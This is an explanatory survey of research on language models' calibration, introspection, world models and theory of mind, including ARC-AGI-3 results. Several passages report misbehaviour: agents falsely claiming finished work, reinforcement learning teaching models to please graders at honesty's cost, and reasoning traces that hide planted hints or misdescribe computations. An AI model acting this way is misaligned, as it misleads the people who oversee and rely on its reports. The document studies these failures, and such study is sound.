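Pre-training tends to produce good calibration, at least in the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. Suppose a model gives 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time. If its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, its average loss is 0.98. Lowering the 90% to 60% would reduce that to 0.67, so gradient descent pushes the model toward 60%.

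Later training can undo this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's curves for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in Anthropic's models, but largely fixed it on three tests by flattening the probabilities with a single fixed setting, so reinforcement learning had distorted the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. They warned that heavier training might do damage this simple correction couldn't fix.

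Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are scored. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

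"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. A wrong answer loses 9 points at a target of 90% and 1 point at 50%, and the 50% case is the same bet as in Barkan and colleagues' contracts.

This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not entirely why they sound so sure, since a grader that looks only at the final answer would give full credit to a correct guess even if the model labelled it as a guess. The argument also doesn't explain why agents falsely report that work is finished when they have evidence in their context window that it isn't. Smyth and colleagues point to research suggesting that reinforcement learning can teach models to aim for what they think a grader will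 reward, even if that means being less honest. An agent trained this way might overclaim even if its self-model were accurate.

The text a model learns from may be another cause. People wrote nearly all of it before the model existed, so the AI systems it describes are older ones. A new model could learn to claim abilities it doesn't have, or to deny abilities it does have because its predecessors lacked them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found in nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly fitted AI assistants in general, which is consistent with this explanation. Asking in the first person made the answers more flattering but no more specific to the model, and frontier models did no better. The pattern could also arise if developers train their models to describe themselves in similar ways.

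### What training for calibration has achieved

If rewards cause much of the problem, changing them should help. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence with each answer and receives

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

which is the usual point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, stating 80% earns 0 on average and stating 40% earns 0.16. The average reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)², so the model does best by stating its true chance *p*, and still gains by raising that chance. RLCR improved calibration on new kinds of question as well as familiar ones, while accuracy stayed high. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports similar gains from another method in models from two families, with 8 and 14 billion weights. Overconfidence therefore doesn't look like a design-level limit,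 because the same kind of network becomes better calibrated when the reward changes.

Even after such training, stated confidence can be too coarse to be useful. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming questions the trained models kept using the same few values for both right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests this may happen because a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If it always states 95%, it gets no training signal showing that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

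Agents are harder to train because the result comes many steps after the prediction. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-weight agent at each step according to whether the whole task succeeded. On simulated household tasks, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss of task success. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise many of the tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, information an owner needs when deciding whether to stop an attempt.

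Hathidara also found that confidence during a task can look more informative than it is. In two of three environments, a rule that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and the amount it had written predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence. A tester should therefore compare estimates made at the same step of different attempts. The untrained agent's stated confidence predicted success less well than how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. This raises the separate question of whether a model can observe its own workings.

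Calibration learned on one kind of work often fails on another. After Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing stories. Its Brier score on the stories was 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time, because it predicted a low chance of success on nearly all of them. Training on a wider mix of tasks raised the AUROC to 0.85 on stories, and from 0.62 to 0.75 on school maths problems that weren't in the mix. *Strangers to Themselves* found that training models on records of their own behaviour brought only narrow gains and changed the behaviour they were learning to describe. An owner who moves an agent from invoices to tax returns should therefore check its predictions against its results on tax returns before relying on them.

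## Testing whether a model can observe its own workings

An agent can predict its success on tax returns from a record of its past results, without observing its own workings. A model that introspects, by contrast, reports an internal state because it has access to that state. A correct report isn't enough to show introspection, because the model may have learned the answer from its training text, or worked it out from what it had already written or from how similar models behave.

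Researchers disagree about what a test of introspection has to rule out. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model isn't introspecting when it describes the process behind its "creative" writing. But they count it as minimal introspection when a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prefers a stricter definition, because under Comșa and Shanahan's a model could introspect by reading its own transcript, which an outsider could read just as well.

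Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions for counting a model's report about its own state as introspection. The report has to be accurate. It has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state has to influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model also has to represent internally that it is in the state before putting this into words. A model pushed towards the word "love" may fail this last condition, saying it is thinking about love only because the push made it likely to produce that word.

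A test can seem to meet these conditions when it doesn't. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences about good and bad behaviour, each with one of two labels calculated from the model's own activations, the numbers its units produce as it reads. After enough examples, the model could label new sentences, apparently by using information about its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained a simple classifier that used only the words of each sentence, and it matched or outperformed the model. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the more common label.

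### Predicting its own answers

A model with private access to its own behaviour should predict that behaviour better than an outsider can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own answers to a prompt, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, and tested both on new sets of prompts.

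Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving at about 35%.

The models also learned to predict how likely their different answers were, although their training examples gave only the most likely answer to each prompt. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts its own behaviour accurately, it should give "a" as the second letter 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On one set of prompts, training reduced the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. When a model was trained on another model's behaviour instead, the error fell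 only to 21.3.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model briefly simulates itself. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", its middle layers would produce "Fuji" and later layers would extract the second letter, "u". This would explain why the trained models failed on long answers. When predicting the main character of a story they would write, they did no better than guessing the most common response, presumably because they couldn't compose a whole story internally before replying.

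The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. This kind of self-knowledge would be more useful to a model's owner than a prediction of the second letter of an answer, which anyone can find by running the model.

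Llama may also have beaten GPT-4o partly because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, included comparisons between near-copies. They used pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", of which only one is grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is

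log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each sentence. It is 2.3 if the model finds the first sentence ten times as likely as the second. For the other measure, the researchers asked the model about the sentences, for example which one was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

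Tests on 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. When asked to pick the right sentence, a model gave answers that matched its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model, such as one with the same training but different random starting weights. An experiment on predicting words had the same result. The models understood the questions well enough to pick the right sentence most of the time, but they seem to have used a different kind of knowledge to answer than they use to produce sentences.

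The two studies are compatible, because Song's models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models did little or no better than guessing the most common answer until they were trained in it. Binder and colleagues also came close to comparing near-copies. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed how it answered other prompts too. On the prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

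Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models that had no such fine-tuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items of four kinds. The model has to:

- predict a particular word among the first ten of its answer
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning about it
- identify which of five wordings of a question produced one of its own responses
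- write ten indirect clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model then has to guess.

The models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (*p* = 0.021). But Naphade and colleagues didn't check the result against near-copies of each model, so the objection from Song's work applies. The clue game was also too easy to reveal differences between the models, since all ten scored above 90%.

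The most surprising result came from the dilemmas, where GPT-5.2 had to answer without reasoning first. It was asked either to solve the dilemma or to predict what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate solutions were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have hidden access to their own long-term behaviour, but their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, points to a simpler explanation. When that model had to predict its choice, it spread its attention over more of the text, which the researchers suggest led it to analyse the dilemma more carefully. More careful analysis would bring a model closer to the answer it reaches after reasoning, even if it did not observe itself.

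### Describing a habit nobody put into words

A tester can also train a model into a new habit using only examples, then ask the model to describe that habit. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025. Lindsey reports that a model they trained to make risky choices described itself as "risk-seeking". Song and colleagues report that another, trained to write insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure".

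These reports are accurate, but they may not require the model to observe its own workings. Risky choices and the word "risky" already appear together in ordinary text, so training that makes the choices more likely could also raise the probability of the word.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, avoid this problem by using random habits. They trained Qwen3 models to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, each with random preferences over five features. A character shopping for washing machines might turn out to like noise. The correct choice is the product with the higher value of

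*U* = Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where the sum covers the five features.

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of a feature on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*ᵢ is how much the character likes that feature. The training data contained only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the preferences as numbers.

Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, showed signs of learning to describe the random preferences. Early in one training run, the preferences implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only about 0.25 with the preferences it stated. Later in the run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

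To find what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer. The later version depended on changes five or six layers nearer the input than the earlier version did. The researchers also took a 14-billion-weight model that couldn't describe its preferences after ordinary training, and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

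Finally, Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the trained add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions. It averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't, so a tester might one day check a self-report without knowing the right answer. But they built all the accurate models on the later version of one network and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. The similarity scores may therefore reflect some other difference between the versions, and the measure needs testing on models with separate histories.

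Even a well-grounded report of a habit may come from stored knowledge. A person can know that she is impatient without noticing the impatience behind today's decision. Singh and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind don't separate knowing about a habit from noticing it as it acts.

### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey used a procedure called concept injection, which deliberately creates a state in a model, to test whether the model can observe that state as it happens. Lindsey first recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern *v* that roughly represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, asked whether it detected one, and added a multiple of *v* to the activations at one layer while it answered.

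A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The same injections didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable.

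A positive report is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a negative report is only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection. With a 20% detection rate and no false alarms, 40% of all trials are missed injections and 50% are correct denials, so a negative report lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%. Sometimes the wording of a denial revealed the injection, as when Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model said it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm.

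The model's reports are even less reliable when they go beyond naming the concept. It described some injected thoughts as unnatural or overly intense, and Lindsey warns that it may have made these descriptions up. The model also did much worse when the prompt didn't mention injections and just asked if it was experiencing anything unusual, with only 2 of 50 answers suggesting awareness of the concept.

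Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to normal use. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it often accepted the word as its own if Lindsey had injected the pattern for bread into its activations before the word appeared. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect. The model apparently checks its output against what it was preparing to say earlier, which could help it detect words that a user has inserted into its answers.

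*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tries to explain how models detect injections. It finds two groups of features in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. "Gate" features promote the default answer, "no". "Evidence carriers" respond to unusual activity in many directions and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

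The ability to detect injections comes from later training, though none of the training described here was about introspection. The pre-trained version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, training on pairs of better and worse answers produced a detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Training it only to imitate the better answers produced a detection rate 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate.

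Later training also seems to hide some of the ability. Models learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the activation pattern behind Gemma's refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Current detection rates are therefore a poor guide to the most these networks could achieve.

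Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the model may be detecting that something is odd without observing its own state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold would detect injections too. To test this, they added trials with no injection, in which a strange prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts. When the researchers added manipulation by text as a possible answer, the models still couldn't distinguish it from injection.

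Gemma3-27B also detected injections but failed this harder test. The circuit in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* may therefore only detect unusual activity in general. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues for a stronger interpretation. It kept the visible text the same and moved the injection between positions to check that the model's reports followed it. The study concludes that models process information about their internal states, and regulate how they express it, before they answer. That is more than detecting unusual activity, but it doesn't show that a model can inspect whatever state it is in.

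A model seems not to notice some of its internal states at all. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour and that researchers could still read from its activations where it formed its answer. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state more often than in matched control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

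### When the explanation and the computation differ

Users ask how a model reached its answer more often than they ask about injected thoughts, and there is direct evidence that the model's explanation can be false. In 2025, Anthropic used circuit tracing to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the total, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how people explain addition in the text that models learn from. Lindsey cites this work as evidence that models can misdescribe their own calculations.

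Written reasoning seems a better source, because the model produces it before the answer and can use it. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint in the prompt. Suppose a model answers C to a history question, but answers B when the prompt mentions that a professor favours B. If this happens reliably, the hint caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In other tests with a bias built into the prompt, models generally gave plausible reasons for their answers without mentioning the bias.

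A reader can therefore learn something from a hint that the reasoning mentions, but can't assume that an unmentioned influence was absent. The same is true of people to some extent. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that weren't the actual causes.

### What the network can read, and what training rewards

Nearly all language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer passes a list of numbers through its layers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Later layers can therefore use the results of earlier ones. Through attention, a layer can also use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. A model answering a question about its last sentence has access to much of the computation that produced that sentence.

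Information can't travel down through a model's layers. What layer 49 computes about a token is available to layer 50 and above, for that token and later ones, but never to layer 38. The model can only get it back to the lower layers by writing it out as text and reading it again, and an outsider can read that text too.

This may explain Atkinson and colleagues' results. In the models that reported their preferences accurately, the training changes that mattered most for both choosing and reporting were at layer 38. In the other models, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. If models put their preferences into words around layer 38, a preference stored at layer 49 comes too late in the computation to be reported. The researchers offer a similar explanation but describe it as speculation.

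Ordinary training gives a model little reason to use the access it has to its own activations, since the people who wrote its training text knew nothing about them. Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that models don't observe their internal states during training, so they can only learn indirect associations with them.

Geiping therefore trains models to report internal facts that a tester can check. The approach is named after proprioception, the sense that tells people where their limbs are. In a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts per layer, for example, the tester can ask which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" in an earlier message. The visible text doesn't contain the answer, and a random guess would be right once in 256 times. The tester can also ask for the third most likely next token at some point, or how uncertain the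 model was there.

The answers have to describe the current model. Each training step changes the weights and may change which expert the model uses, so an answer that was correct earlier may no longer be. Geiping argues for recalculating the answers throughout training, because a model trained on outdated answers can only learn to guess them from the text.

Geiping reports that modern models can learn several of these skills without losing other abilities. This is good evidence that poor access to internal states comes largely from a lack of training. But it doesn't show that the models monitor themselves in any general way, and Geiping deliberately uses a definition that leaves open how the information reaches a model's report. A model that can name its experts might still be unable to explain why it recommended one medicine over another.

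### Is poor self-modelling built in?

The one-way flow through the layers restricts what a model can report, but the architecture isn't the main obstacle. Atkinson and colleagues got much better reports from the same architecture by training only its earlier layers. Scale seems to help, though not reliably, and larger models still misreport their work. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's experiments, but among the other Claude models, the ability to detect injections didn't closely follow general ability.

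The answer to the training question is also no, because different training improves self-prediction, injection detection and reports of internal facts. It improves predictions of success too, though often only on familiar kinds of work. Scaffolds can supply part of what is missing. A log records what an agent did, past results can be used to correct its confidence, and outside tools can sometimes detect internal states that it doesn't report. None of these can yet fully explain why a model made a particular decision.

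Present evidence therefore suggests that poor self-modelling is mainly a limit of training rather than design, and developers can reduce it one skill at a time. But nobody has yet shown that such training gives a model general knowledge of itself, so the first AGI could easily still have this weakness. Buyers, and anyone who wants to use self-reports as safety evidence, should trust only the kinds of report that testers have checked on the model in question.

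## Testing a model's picture of the world and of other minds

It's hard to check what a model reports about its own workings, because the tester often doesn't know the right answer either. A model's picture of a street or a board game is easier to check, since the tester can compare it with the actual street or game.

Suppose someone moved a shelf in a warehouse this morning, and a robot has to fetch a box from behind it. The tester has three separate things to find out:

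- **Represented:** does the robot's network contain the shelf's new position?
- **Coherent:** does that position fit the rest of its picture of the warehouse? If the shelf now stands in a doorway, the robot should treat the doorway as blocked.
- **Used:** does the robot drive round the shelf?

A robot that fetches the box may still fail on coherence, because its usual route may happen to avoid the doorway.

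### A board the model never saw

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the moves of millions of Othello games. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. The model saw only lists of moves such as "A4", not the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. By the end of training, only about 0.01% of its predictions were illegal.

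To find out whether the model represented the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts some fact from a model's activations. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with roughly a quarter of the time when it read a network with random weights.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a slightly different board, for instance one with a single disc flipped. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had had no effect.

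*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and that a weighted sum of its activations is enough to recover this. Earlier researchers had needed a more complicated probe because they looked for black and white, and a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

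So training a network to predict the next token can be enough to give it a world model that it uses. But Othello is an easy case, because the board is small and random games include many different positions.

### Good directions from a bad map

Real street data gave a different result. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan to predict the next turn. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as north, north-west and east. The models became very good at finding short, legal routes.

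Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a single map could explain the model's answers. If two routes end at the same junction, the same turns should be possible from there. A model that allows a left turn after one route but not after the other can't be following one consistent map. The taxi models often contradicted themselves in this way, and the map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' output contained streets that don't exist.

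They also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal one and let it continue from there. Vafa told MIT News in 2024 that closing 1% of the possible streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. On a route of 40 turns with a 1% chance of a detour at each, the chance of at least one detour is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the routes were that long, a fall to 67% would mean that the model failed on almost every route with a detour.

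A model trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than models trained on short routes. Short routes stick to sensible streets, so they include few of the places where a detour might lead. At least part of the failure therefore came from the training data.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examined the taxi model and questioned whether its map was bad. A driver with a perfect map who has lost track of which corner he is on will still make impossible turns, and anyone who draws a map from those turns will get nonsense. A map reconstructed from a model's output therefore can't show whether the model's own map is incoherent or whether the model failed to track its position or choose a turn. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that the model had no proper map, but the model's directions are just as unreliable in either case.

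Tracking a position takes many small updates, one after another, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to make them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a narrow transformer with 48 layers and 88 million weights on the same task. Adding layers improved the results substantially, but widening the network hardly helped. The study left out test routes that needed longer planning than the training routes, because a model with a coherent map can still fail at planning.

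### Accurate orbits without gravity

A model can make nearly perfect predictions without learning the law behind them. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, which for masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r* is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is a constant.

Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to a quarter. The law covers falling apples and rockets as well as orbits, while a rule about ellipses applies only to orbits.

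In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained model extrapolates from a small amount of data on a new task. Here the task was to predict the force on a planet. If the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to get the other forces right.

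The model got the forces badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they found a different, strange one for each sample of solar systems. Kepler would probably have failed this test too, and the original training didn't reward the model for finding forces. The study is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but it doesn't show that a transformer can't learn one.

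The same probe complicates the Othello result. When Vafa and colleagues gave Othello models a new task, the models tended to extrapolate from which moves were legal rather than from the whole board. Two boards can have different discs but the same legal moves, and training a model only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them. A tester may be able to read the full board from a model's activations and still find that the model relies on something simpler when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on the probe did better after fine-tuning on tasks that depended on the world model, so a buyer who plans to fine-tune a model has a reason to run the probe.

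### Learning a game without instructions

These experiments tested what models had learned from large amounts of data about one small world. An agent in a new job has to figure out how an unfamiliar world works from a few observations, and ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test this ability.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark from a series that tests learning on unfamiliar tasks. In each game, an agent sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it was included only if at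 least two of them finished it.

If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that finished only the first level of every game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%.

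When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A model would get that score by completing only the first level, at the human pace, in about one game in 13. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

That last score is for the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize puts around every model so that it can compare them on equal terms. The model chooses what to write in its notes, and the harness carries these forward to later turns. Astra also scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses a long history instead of dropping it. The two figures are from the same month and the same model, so the difference between them isn't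 progress over time. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra got nearly full marks with the adapter, even when it used the least reasoning. Its lower scores on the Standard harness therefore seem to come mostly from losing track of what it had worked out, rather than from being unable to work it out.

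OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history got too long, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. On the public games, it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard approach to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, but a buyer will care more about how the model performs in the software it will run in.

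The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that everyone solved all of them. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. On 96.0% of levels, Astra with the adapter and maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Its 62.7% run cost about $26,000, or about $475 for each of 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempt before bonuses.

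Astra's notes are also some of the clearest evidence of a world model in this work. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and the order of its planned moves in its own shorthand. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with moving patrols by writing programs to find paths, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. A tester can read such a model without a probe and see where it goes wrong.

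ARC Prize's *Results* listed still higher scores by 22 November 2026, with GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits the harness, but GPT-6's score on it is 99.95%, so these are probably Provider Adapter scores and not comparable with 62.7%. Many other models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test of static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

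There are two reasons to be cautious about the top scores. First, developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize thinks this happened, by accident or design, with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones, which makes such training harder but doesn't rule it out. Second, the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI.

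### Beliefs that differ from the facts

To predict a person, a model has to represent what that person thinks is true. This isn't needed for a patrol in a maze game, which follows its route whatever anyone believes.

Psychologists use the false-belief test to find out whether children can model other people's beliefs. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box, Sally comes back, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "the basket" has kept Sally's belief separate from the facts. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, the right answer would be the box, and a child who knew nothing about beliefs could get it right. Children usually pass at about age four.

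Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, claimed in early 2023 that large language models had begun to pass false-belief tasks as well. The journal version of his paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used 40 such tasks. A model got credit for a task only if it also answered seven close variants correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, while GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

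Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded to the first version with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it holds chocolate, and GPT-3.5 got this right. Ullman then made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label.

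Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a good average score, because the standard stories are common in training text and a model could learn to answer them without learning anything about belief. But failing the transparent-bag version doesn't necessarily show that a model misunderstands Sam's mind. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi et al., 2024) found that models often missed the step from "the bag is transparent" to "Sam can recognise what is in it". That mistake is partly about how transparent bags work, so a weak world model can look like weak theory of mind.

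### Knowing a belief and predicting an action

A model may correctly identify what someone believes but not use that belief to predict or judge their actions. *SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 short stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable.

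GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 49.5% of those about behaviour, which is no better than chance. It scored 15.3% on whether the action was reasonable. It seems to have judged people like Mary unreasonable for ignoring facts that, according to its own answers, they didn't know. When the researchers reminded the model of its earlier answer and prompted it to think about what the character knew, its score rose to 93.5% on behaviour and 94.7% on judgement. The model could already infer what characters knew, but often didn't use this without prompting. A reasoning model, o1-preview, scored about 84% on behaviour without such help.

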